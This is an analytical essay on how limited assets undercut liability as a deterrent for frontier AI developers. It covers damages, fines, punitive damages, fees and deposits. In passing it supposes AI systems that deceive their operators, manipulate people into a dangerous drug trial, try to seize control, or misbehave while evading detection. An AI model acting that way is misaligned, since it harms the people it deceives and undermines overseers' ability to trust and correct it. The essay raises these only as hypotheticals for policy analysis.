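A fine set well above a company's gain deters the company only if it can pay, and the same is true of damages. Anyone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter the harm beyond what they can pay for. The term applies to a penniless driver, and also to a company with $100 billion that might cause $1 trillion of harm.

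### Why a bigger fine stops working

If a court orders a company to pay for the harm an accident caused, the company can pay no more than its assets are worth. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. An accident would cost that person $30,000, the same as if the harm were only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives them no further reason to be careful.

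Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its next model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A $3 billion precaution would halve that chance. Cutting the risk by half a percentage point saves society $5 billion on average, so the precaution is worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than $100 billion, so the precaution saves it only half a percent of that, or $0.5 billion, on average. The developer won't spend $3 billion to save $0.5 billion.

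A court could triple the award without changing this calculation. Fines have the same limit. If the state catches offenders with probability *p*, a larger fine raises the expected payment only up to *pA*.

The deterrence multiplier can raise a fine above what a company can pay, even when the company could pay for the harm itself. Suppose the state catches one offender in five and a breach does $30 billion of expected harm. The right fine is $150 billion, which a developer with $100 billion can't pay. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, the most the developer can expect to lose is $20 billion, which is less than the harm.

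The developer could pay a fine imposed before the disaster for skipping the $3 billion precaution, but it could never pay for the disaster itself. Skipping the precaution does $5 billion of expected harm, so with the same multiplier of five, the fine would be $25 billion.

Shavell also points out that a judgment-proof company may take on risks it should avoid altogether. His example is an electric utility that has only $100 million to lose and therefore builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Suppose the developer's model would earn $4 billion in profit and cause $10 billion in expected harm. With $100 billion in assets, the developer expects to pay only $1 billion, so it releases the model and comes out $3 billion ahead.

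### Strict liability and negligence

Negligence can give a judgment-proof company a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. Shavell credits this point to Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), which derives it for risk-neutral companies without insurance.

The precaution is worth twice as much to the developer under negligence as under strict liability. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so taking the precaution removes the 1 percent chance of losing everything. Under strict liability, it only reduces that chance to 0.5 percent, because the developer must still pay if the harm occurs.

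| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Is the $3 billion precaution worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Under neither rule |
| $400 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | Only under negligence |
| $700 billion | $3.5 billion | $7 billion | Under both |
| $1 trillion or more | $5 billion | $10 billion | Under both |

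Negligence starts to work once the developer has $300 billion, and strict liability once it has $600 billion. A developer with $100 billion is far below both thresholds.

The advantage depends on the court. If judges don't know that the precaution exists, or don't think a reasonable developer would have taken it, a developer that skips it owes nothing, and negligence gives it no incentive to take it.

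Requiring proof of causation can also remove negligence's advantage. In the example, half of the disasters would have happened even with the precaution. If the court could tell which ones, a careless developer would pay only for the others, and taking the precaution would save it $0.5 billion under negligence, the same as under strict liability. *Disappearing Defendants V. Judgment Proof Injurers* argues more generally that negligence is better only under certain conditions, which don't always hold once courts ask whether the carelessness caused the harm.

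Another objection is that a company that a disaster would bankrupt is partly spending its victims' money when it spends on safety, because they would otherwise collect that money after the disaster. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that when precautions cost money rather than effort, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. For rare disasters the effect is tiny. With the precaution in place, the developer has a 0.5 percent chance of losing everything, so the discount on its $3 billion is about $15 million.

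A negligence rule also doesn't influence the decision to release the model. A developer that takes the precaution still exposes others to $5 billion of expected harm and pays for none of it.

### Companies choose how much they can lose

Shavell's model treats a company's assets as given, but a company can reduce the assets a court can reach. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) argues that shareholders will take spare cash out as dividends rather than leave it where accident victims could claim it.

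The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on American liability for oil spills. In response, Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would cut back shipments to the United States in their own vessels. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and to bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shippers prepared to put each tanker in a separate company so that they could lose only one ship to claims from a spill. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. Most of those years came before the Act, so it can't explain the whole increase.

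Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behavior across the American economy. They studied diseases that appear long after workers are exposed to a hazard, which gives an employer years to move its assets. Their regressions covered the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when employers' liability for such diseases rose sharply, and measured an industry's hazard by how often its workers were exposed to proven or suspected carcinogens. After liability rose, small firms entered the more hazardous industries at significantly higher rates. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that large companies were probably spinning off their dangerous work to protect the rest of their assets.

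Small firms might have taken up dangerous work even if no large company had spun anything off. As van ’t Veld and his coauthors point out, a firm with little to lose has lower expected liability costs, so it can undercut a richer rival. They cite a later study of the same data, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, that found more direct evidence of large companies giving up stages of production. Either way, dangerous work moved toward firms that couldn't pay for the harm it could cause.

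Liability can still be useful when a firm can't pay for all the harm it causes. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states as they adopted strict liability for pollution at different times. It finds that strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe, once it accounts for the possibility that releases influenced which states adopted the rule. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number didn't necessarily grow.

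#### When parent companies stopped paying

The best evidence on judgment-proof companies comes from a Supreme Court decision that changed when parent companies must pay for their subsidiaries' pollution. Under the federal Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency can make a polluter pay to clean up a toxic site, even one that has closed. If the polluter was a subsidiary with no money, the agency wants to collect from the parent company. Some federal appeals courts had allowed this whenever the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to control it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable as the operator of a site only if it ran the polluting facility itself.

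The ruling protected parent companies in regions where courts had used the broad test and changed little where courts already used a narrow one. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used that difference as a natural experiment. Their sample had 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants across the two kinds of region, matching plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so that a change in one company's strategy or in demand for one chemical wouldn't distort the result.

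In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than other plants. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer production changes that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not change detectably, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they spent less on prevention, not because they produced more. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where a parent's protection is most likely to matter. Akey and Appel kept the 5 to 9 percent estimate in their 2021 *Journal of Finance* version.

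An increase of 5 to 9 percent is modest, perhaps because the plants still had to obey other environmental laws. The study covers routine pollution, so it can't show how a company would treat a 1 percent chance of a disaster. But it shows that managers cut back on safety after a change in the law that affected only who would pay if the subsidiary couldn't.

Companies may already keep their riskiest work in subsidiaries, separate from the parent's assets. Lee and Bansal studied 7,400 American businesses belonging to the 67 largest US-based chemical groups. According to *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* (2024), the heaviest polluters were overwhelmingly far below the parent in the chain of ownership. The groups may be trying to avoid liability, or they may buy existing factories and leave them in the companies that already owned them.

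### What PG&E's victims received

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, started the Camp Fire in 2018 and pleaded guilty in June 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Judge Michael Deems said a person convicted of the same crimes would probably get about 90 years in prison.

California law limited a corporation's fine to $10,000 for each manslaughter count, so PG&E owed $840,000 for 84 deaths, plus $50,000 for unlawfully causing a fire. State fees and the cost of the prosecution brought the total to $4 million, according to Fortune (2020). Courthouse News divides the sum into a maximum fine of $3.5 million and $500,000 for the county's investigation. At the federal government's current value of $14.2 million per statistical life, the 84 deaths come to about $1.2 billion, or about 300 times what PG&E paid. The fine was small because of the statute, since PG&E could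 have paid far more than $4 million even in bankruptcy.

PG&E filed for bankruptcy facing damages claims from several fires, and it agreed to pay more than $25 billion in total to emerge from bankruptcy. Individual victims of fires in 2015, 2017 and 2018 got a settlement with a nominal value of $13.5 billion, which went into the Fire Victim Trust. The trust's administrators reviewed each claim and decided what it was worth. The trust reported these totals as of October 31, 2026:

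| | |
|---|---|
| Eligible claimants | 66,530 |
| Amount awarded | $19.57 billion |
| Amount paid | $13.96 billion |
| Final payment per dollar awarded | 71.25 cents |

A family whose losses the Fire Victim Trust valued at $400,000 received $285,000, or 71.25 percent. The trust set its first general payment at 30 percent in March 2021 and made the last one, of 1.25 percent, in October 2026, almost eight years after the Camp Fire. Some of the money came from lawsuits against other companies, including a tree-trimming contractor, so PG&E's own contribution covered less than 71.25 percent.

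PG&E paid the insurance companies and California governments entirely in cash. It gave the fire victims' trust cash and PG&E shares, so the victims' compensation depended partly on the stock price of the company responsible for the fires. "In bankruptcy, no one gets 100%," the trustee, Cathy Yanni, told a reporter in an article posted by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

A court may be unable to collect everything a failing company owns, because lenders, insurers and governments want their shares and the public may need the company to survive. PG&E, for example, kept running its network throughout its bankruptcy. A bigger criminal fine would have come out of the same money. If the state had fined PG&E $1.2 billion and taken it out of the victims' settlement, the victims would have received about 65 cents on the dollar.

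Governments also fail to recover their full claims when firms go bankrupt. The Environmental Protection Agency sought $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura for toxic sites. All three filed for bankruptcy, and Akey and Appel report that the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

### Can frontier developers pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether leading AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one firm. Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive it, since each had hundreds of billions of dollars in assets and in yearly revenue, but most start-ups could not. It was unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI could, because they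 didn't have the money but might have been able to raise it.

Trout's financial figures date from around mid-2025, when Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in an offering worth about $81 billion, and the stock market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of that day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Anthropic now passes Trout's $20 billion test. If the company sold all the shares itself, the offering alone raised four times that amount before fees.

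OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). A $20 billion bill would equal about five and a half months of losses at that rate. OpenAI has no profits to pay it from, so it would have to use its cash reserves or raise the money from investors. Investors might well agree if they still expected the company to make far more than $20 billion.

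#### Why market value is not money

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. It measures what investors think the company's future profits are worth today, and most of it was never in the company's bank account. It can also change quickly, even without a disaster. Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026) that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week. By December 4 they were about 45 percent above it, according to another Fortune article. That implies the company's market value rose from under $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in a couple of weeks.

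A disaster would reduce a developer's market value just when it needed that value to pay for the damage. Suppose a developer is worth $1.75 trillion on Monday, and on Tuesday its model causes $500 billion of damage. Customers leave and governments suspend its best models, so investors now think the business is worth only $400 billion, even before subtracting the damages it owes. Nobody will put in $500 billion to rescue a business worth $400 billion. The developer goes bankrupt, and its victims get at most $400 billion, even though its market value on Monday was more than three times the damage.

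They would probably get less. Trout notes that AI start-ups' assets are mostly intangible, such as algorithms and skilled staff, and that California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The most valuable asset left might be the weights of the model that caused the disaster, which a government may not allow anyone to run. Chips and data centers are easier to sell, but the most likely buyers are other AI companies, and a bad enough accident would hurt them too.

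Market value is a better guide to deterrence. Shareholders can lose their whole stake in a bankrupt company, including its expected future profits, even if none of that value reaches the victims. The $3 billion precaution in the earlier example cut the risk of disaster by half a percentage point. If a disaster would wipe out $1.75 trillion of shareholder value, the precaution saves shareholders $8.75 billion on average, so they should want the company to buy it. Anthropic may therefore have much more reason to be careful than its cash alone would give it, if its managers consider the company's long-term value.

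But that incentive also stops growing. Halving a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster is worth $50 billion to society but only $8.75 billion to the shareholders, so they would turn down a $20 billion precaution that everyone else would want.

#### It depends on the size of the harm

The next table shows the most a company could pay as a share of the harm it caused. The first column lists the assets a court could collect after the disaster, not the company's market value before it.

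| Collectable assets | $1 billion of harm | $20 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| $500 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

All the leading developers can probably pay for $1 billion in harm, the threshold for a catastrophe in recent AI laws, but probably none can pay for $1 trillion. Trout's test falls near the lower end of this range, so it shows only that the richest companies could pay for the sort of accident that insurers might cover.

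Even the richest companies may be able to keep their assets out of a court's reach. If a separate Alphabet subsidiary had built or run the model, the victims might be able to sue only the subsidiary, not Alphabet itself. An owner's personal wealth may also be out of reach, because a shareholder normally loses only the value of the shares. Trout thought xAI was less likely to be judgment-proof than other start-ups partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backed it, but any payment from Musk beyond the value of his shares would normally be voluntary.

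A legislature can deal with this by making parent companies liable for what their AI subsidiaries do. That would remove the protection parents gained in *Bestfoods*, and Akey and Appel's results suggest that it would make at least some of them more careful. It wouldn't help with a start-up that has no rich parent.

Another option is to ban companies from training frontier models unless they have enough assets to pay for an accident. Shavell objects that such a rule excludes companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. His example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. A firm willing to pay that $100,000 should be allowed to operate, even if it doesn't have $2 million. The problem is much worse for frontier AI, since a rule requiring $1 trillion in collectable assets would probably exclude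 every company.

#### Other reasons for too little care

Trout was surprised to conclude that a shortage of assets isn't the biggest distortion in the industry. He doesn't think Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. Developers are racing for a market that they expect to be enormous, and some of their leaders believe that the winner will shape the future of humanity. Competitors also get part of the benefit of a company's safety research, and they bear part of the damage when its accident ruins the whole industry's reputation. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

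This is an appeal to intuition, and $80 billion is too small to test the theory for a disaster that costs a trillion. Still, he is probably right that money wouldn't be enough. A chief executive who thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, when it is really 1 in 100, will skip the $3 billion precaution even if the company could pay for all the harm.

### Harms that leave nobody to collect

Some disasters would leave no court able to collect anything. This would happen if an AI system killed everyone, if a war destroyed the courts, or if a company became more powerful than the government trying to fine it. Trout cites a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, that a company with a decisive lead could turn its economic dominance into political control.

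These risks are uninsurable, meaning that the harm is too large for any insurer to cover or for any court to collect damages for. The money would run out at a level of harm far below extinction. By Trout's figures, all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a single $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it.

The people who run an AI company would die in such a disaster too, which gives them some reason to prevent it, but their own lives are a tiny part of the harm. If they also believe a rival will build the same model a few months later, they may think holding back would hardly improve their chances of survival.

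Trout hopes that protection against smaller catastrophes will also reduce the risk of extinction, and sometimes it should. Suppose better security costs $150 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by 2 percentage points and the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a point. A developer that could pay for the accident saves $200 million on average, so it buys the security, which also lowers the extinction risk for everyone else. If the security cut the chance of the accident by only 1 percentage point, the developer would save $100 million and wouldn't buy it, however much the extinction risk mattered. And a test for a danger that only far more capable models could pose may prevent no ordinary accidents, so the threat of damages may give a developer no reason to run it.

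## Charging for the risk before a disaster

A company that could never pay for a disaster can often pay the expected harm from the risk it took. For a 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm, that is $100 million, which any of the leading developers could afford. The state or a court could therefore charge a developer for the risk while the company is still solvent and the courts still work.

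### Penalizing the act instead of the harm

A penalty for the risky act itself works on companies with much less money than a penalty charged only after harm. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives an example in which someone can gain $50 from an act that has a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the law makes people pay only when harm occurs, the threat deters only someone with at least $500, because a 10 percent chance of losing $500 is an expected loss of $50. If the law is certain to fine the act itself, the threat deters anyone with at least $50.

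The gap between the damages and the fine needed to deter a violation grows as the harm becomes rarer. If a developer saves $50 million by running a 1-in-100,000 risk of disaster, the threat of damages afterward outweighs the saving only if the company has more than $5 trillion to lose. A fine for running the risk would need to be just above $50 million if the state caught every violation, or just above $250 million if it caught one in five.

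Shavell thinks this helps explain why governments regulate fire safety, food and nuclear plants instead of relying on victims to sue. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) also considers whether victims would sue, who knows more about the risk and what each system costs to run. Developers' limited assets and the difficulty of suing over diffuse harm favor regulating frontier AI. But developers know more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability.

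Because regulators know too little to judge every risk, they regulate conduct that is clearly bad and easy to check. In Shavell's example, a fire code requires a hotel to have sprinklers but doesn't limit how much wood it can keep in the basement. Skipping a promised safety test is like leaving out the sprinklers. Deciding whether a developer trained its model well enough to trust it with an internet connection is more like deciding how much wood is safe, and nobody yet knows how to write that rule.

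Act-based penalties also require more cases. If 100 developers each ran a 2 percent risk of an accident, the state would have to pursue all 100 for taking the risk, but only about two if it penalized only those who caused harm. *The Scope of Punishment* (Garoupa and Obidzinski) found that the two approaches deter risk-neutral offenders equally well but that act-based sanctions punish more people. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together.

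### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to charge AI developers for large risks when small accidents happen. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes doing this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss. A developer would owe them when its model caused an accident that the developer could pay for, but that suggested a much worse one could easily have happened. The punitive damages would cover the expected harm from the catastrophe that didn't happen.

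Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million, and a 10 percent chance of a $10 million accident. The court can charge for the risk of catastrophe only if the accident happens, so the punitive damages have to be ten times $100 million, or $1 billion. With $10 million in compensation, the developer then pays $1.01 billion. On average it pays $101 million per release, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe and the accident combined. The calculation works like the deterrence multiplier, with the chance of an accident replacing the chance of getting caught.

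In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

Here *N* is the expected harm that no court could collect for, which is $100 million. *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss, which is $10 million if one company suffered all of it. *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the release, which is 10 percent of $10 million, or $1 million. If the last fraction equals one, *S* is $1 billion.

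The punitive damages depend heavily on how a court reads *CT*. Weil defines it as expected harm but also suggests estimating it from the actual harm. In this example the actual harm is $10 million, and using that figure would cut the punitive damages to $100 million. Since the accident happens only one time in ten, the developer would then pay, on average, $10 million in punitive damages for a $100 million risk.

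Weil's main illustration has a similar gap. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI system that tricks and pressures people into joining a trial of a dangerous drug. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each plaintiff gets an extra $20 million. But $2 billion is the right total only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If it had a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the total should be $20 billion.

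A $2 billion total gives each plaintiff about 200 times their loss, and a $20 billion total about 2,000 times. Weil would send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund.

### Which accidents count most

Many of the accidents a model causes have little to do with catastrophe, so the last fraction in Weil's formula shifts the charge toward accidents related to catastrophic risk. *EP* is an elasticity that measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. *EA* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

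The next table splits the 10 percent chance of an accident between two kinds, each costing $10 million. The average elasticity is 0.6.

| Accident | Chance | Elasticity | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model deceives its operators | 5% | 1 | $1.67 billion |
| Model miscalculates invoices | 5% | 0.2 | $333 million |

The developer still expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages, but five-sixths of that now comes from deception.

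If invoice errors were the only small accidents a model could cause, the developer would owe the full $100 million for them under the formula, even though fixing them would barely reduce the chance of a catastrophe. In a reply to a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil gives a stricter version, which allows punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. That version avoids the problem, but a developer whose accidents were all like the invoice errors would then pay for only part of the risk it created.

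### Fewer accidents, same risk

A developer might respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. The formula partly guards against this. If a cheap filter halved the chance of the $10 million accident to 5 percent, *CT* would fall to $500,000 and the punitive damages would double to $2 billion. The developer would still expect to pay $100 million for the catastrophic risk and would save only $500,000 in expected compensation.

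This safeguard can fail in two ways. A developer that eliminates all compensable accidents never pays punitive damages. And as accidents become rarer, the damages needed in each one soon exceed what the company owns. This table shows the effect for the same $100 million risk.

| Accidents per catastrophe | Chance of an accident | Punitive damages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | $1 billion |
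| 1,000 | 1% | $10 billion |
| 100 | 0.1% | $100 billion |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 trillion |

Weil accepts this limit. His *Your AI Breaks It?* says that punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, but probably can't deal with the most extreme risks if there are only ten. He repeats the point in *The limits of liability* (2024).

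Weil is fairly hopeful that there would be enough warning shots. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he describes models that give themselves away because their goals are limited to the task at hand, and others that try to seize control and fail. He adds that companies respond to the awards they expect, so the accidents need not happen. But the interviewer, Daniel Filan, worries about a model that either behaves well or does something terrible and gets away with it. Such a model is the most dangerous kind, and it might produce hardly any warning shots.

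A race between developers makes warning shots even less effective. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which two players compete to deploy a very powerful AI. The winner gets nearly everything, but a catastrophe would ruin both players, whichever of them caused it. In this model, each player faces that loss whether it goes first or waits, so the loss doesn't affect its decision, and making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race. Smaller disasters don't slow it either, because the prize for winning remains.

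Liability that falls only on the player who deploys doesn't cancel out this way. Tan finds that it can stop premature deployment if it reaches twice the loss that the catastrophe would cause one player. No company could pay that much after a catastrophe. Tan replies that the threat still works because a developer can't tell in advance whether a failure will be survivable. But this argument covers only failures small enough that someone could still collect the penalty. Tan also assumes that a player gains no safety by waiting. A company that could use the time to make its own model safer, or to persuade its rival to wait too, would have more reason to hold back.

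### What courts would have to accept

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that followed ordinary industry practice would usually not owe them, even if it had to pay compensation. Weil argues that this requirement makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence, because compensation can be too small to deter a company whether it is careful or malicious. But he said on the AXRP podcast that courts probably won't drop the requirement, and noted that they hadn't followed the advice of the more prestigious Polinsky and Shavell on punitive damages either. State legislatures could abolish the requirement, though he concedes that when they change liability law, they nearly always make it harder to sue.

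The Constitution is a bigger obstacle because a state can't legislate around it. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). An insurer refused to settle claims over a fatal car crash, exposing its customer to a judgment far above his coverage. He and his wife sued, and the Utah Supreme Court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The US Supreme Court threw out the punitive award, saying that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and that a lower ratio may be the limit when compensation is substantial.

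Weil's $1 billion on top of $10 million is a ratio of 100 to 1. A limit of 9 to 1 would reduce the $1 billion to $90 million. With a 10 percent chance of the accident, the developer would then expect to pay $9 million for a $100 million risk. With a limit of 1 to 1, it would expect to pay $1 million.

The Utah court had used something close to the deterrence multiplier. It relied on testimony that State Farm would be punished in at most one in 50,000 cases, because its conduct was hard to detect. The Supreme Court held that the Utah court's reasons had no bearing on whether the award was reasonable or proportionate to the harm.

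Weil has a better precedent in the US Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, had used a worthless deed to try to win back royalties it had promised another company. The victim lost only the $19,000 it spent defending itself in court, but the justices upheld $10 million in punitive damages, more than 500 times that loss. The lead opinion cited the millions of dollars at stake if the scheme had worked, and gave the example of a man who fires into a crowd and happens to break only a $10 pair of glasses, which is very close to Weil's idea of a near miss.

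However, TXO acted in bad faith, and the potential victim was the company that sued. In *State Farm*, the Court compared punitive damages with the actual or potential harm *to the plaintiff*, and in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, which would include nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe. Some lower courts have interpreted potential harm broadly, and *State Farm at Three*, a law review article, criticizes several for stretching the idea to fit large awards within a single-digit ratio. Even those courts would struggle to count $10 trillion of harm to the whole world as harm to one hospital patient.

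Weil thinks a statute would help, because the Court is partly concerned that companies have fair notice of how severe a penalty could be. A statute that set high fines could also help because the Court compares punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm*, it contrasted the $145 million award with a $10,000 fine for fraud. A developer facing a $1 billion award in California could likewise point to the state's $1 million maximum fine. A low maximum fine might therefore reduce what victims can win in court.

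### Who decides what the risk was

Using Weil's formula requires an estimate of *N*, and experts disagree enormously about it. If one witness puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10 million, the punitive damages after the $10 million accident are $100 billion under the first estimate and $10 million under the second.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, even if nobody writes it down. Weil also argues that a jury would make its estimate after seeing how the model failed, so it would know more than a regulator did before the release. But the jury would still have to judge what a reasonable developer should have thought at the time, which people find hard once they know how things turned out.

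He also argues that large jury errors are acceptable as long as awards are right on average, because developers respond to the average. That works for awards a company can pay. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, and juries award $200 billion half the time and nothing the other half. A developer with $100 billion would pay only $50 billion on average, because it can't pay more than it has.

Valuing the worst outcomes is also difficult. In most states, families can sue for what they lost through a death, but nobody can recover what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Weil told AXRP that a strict reading of these laws would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since no relatives would survive to suffer a loss. Multiplying the government's $14.2 million per statistical life by eight billion people instead gives about $114 quadrillion. Charging a developer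 for a one-in-a-million chance of that loss would come to $114 billion, which is more than some developers could pay.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts could do this well. He expects their estimates to be improvised and vary widely, and he thinks accidents that reliably track uninsurable risks may be hard to find. He also suspects that developers would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. This preference for lawyers seems likely, given the range of numbers a jury might hear, unless a legislature sets out how to calculate the risk.

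The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a simpler rule, which Weil and Filan discuss. A court would count the warning signs in an accident, such as an AI improving itself, and multiply the damages by a fixed amount for each one. If each sign tripled the damages, four signs would multiply them by 81. Companies could predict the damages more easily, but Weil objects that the rule gives every sign equal weight and that many of the signs are matters of degree.

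### Fees and deposits

Trout proposes charging developers a mandatory fee for each training run above a certain size, based on the run's estimated risk. A government agency would put a value on various disasters, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate their probabilities. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay more for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee.

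A fee works even if the model never causes a small accident, so it covers the case where Weil's plan is weakest. But someone has to estimate the risk of every large training run in advance, with less information than a jury would have. Weil compares this with a carbon tax. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, while two AI models of the same size can pose very different risks. If the fee depended mainly on computing power, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. Trout describes the same flaw in the fees that American nuclear plants once paid for government indemnity. Those fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so they gave operators no reason to run it more safely.

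With collateral, the developer deposits money with the state before it trains or releases a model. It gets the deposit back if it complies and loses some or all of it if it breaks the rules. Shareholders can't take the deposit out as dividends, and the developer can't avoid the penalty by putting the model in an empty subsidiary. Almost no developer could put up a deposit big enough for the worst disaster, but one that covers an act-based fine can be far smaller. For the developer that saved $50 million by running a 1-in-100,000 risk, the deposit would be about $250 million instead of $5 trillion. If tying up that money cost 5 percent a year, the developer would pay $12.5 million annually.

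Collateral guarantees payment but doesn't determine how much the developer should owe. Insurance premiums also charge the developer in advance, based on an insurer's estimate of the risk.

### Graded fines and bounties

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission grades violations by their potential as well as actual consequences, so a plant can pay the highest fine without releasing any radiation. The four severity levels in its Enforcement Policy also take account of willfulness and whether the violation interfered with the regulator's work. Fines at Level I start from the full base amount, at Level II from 80 percent of it and at Level III from 50 percent. Level IV violations usually carry no fine.

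This would give California and Illinois the scale of severity that their AI laws lack, but the nuclear fines are a poor model. The base amount for a power reactor is a few hundred thousand dollars, and fines for the most serious violations are only twice those for Level III violations, even though the risks can differ by a factor of hundreds. For many reactor problems, the Commission also estimates how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the core. It rates the problem green if the increase is below one in a million and red if it is above one in 10,000, and it responds mainly with more inspections. An AI regulator could attach fines to such a scale, but nuclear engineers have decades of experience calculating how reactors fail. A few broad grades based on observable facts, such as whether a model had internet access or deceived its operators, would be more realistic for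 AI.

All of these fines depend on someone discovering the violation. Hanson's fine-insured bounties would pay private people to find violations. Whoever proved one would collect the fine, and every potential offender would need insurance to guarantee payment. This could work well for violations that only a developer's own staff can see. If skipping tests creates $200 million of expected harm, a bounty that raised the chance of detection from one in five to four in five would lower the right fine from $1 billion to $250 million.

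Shavell (2003) lists several problems with bounties in general. They invite false accusations, and several people may waste effort hunting for the same violation. Bounty hunters also earn more when there are more violations, while the public wants fewer. An engineer who noticed a missing safeguard might wait to report it until its absence became a finable offense. Offering a smaller reward for early warnings, in addition to the bounty, would reduce that temptation.

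### The break-ins of 2026

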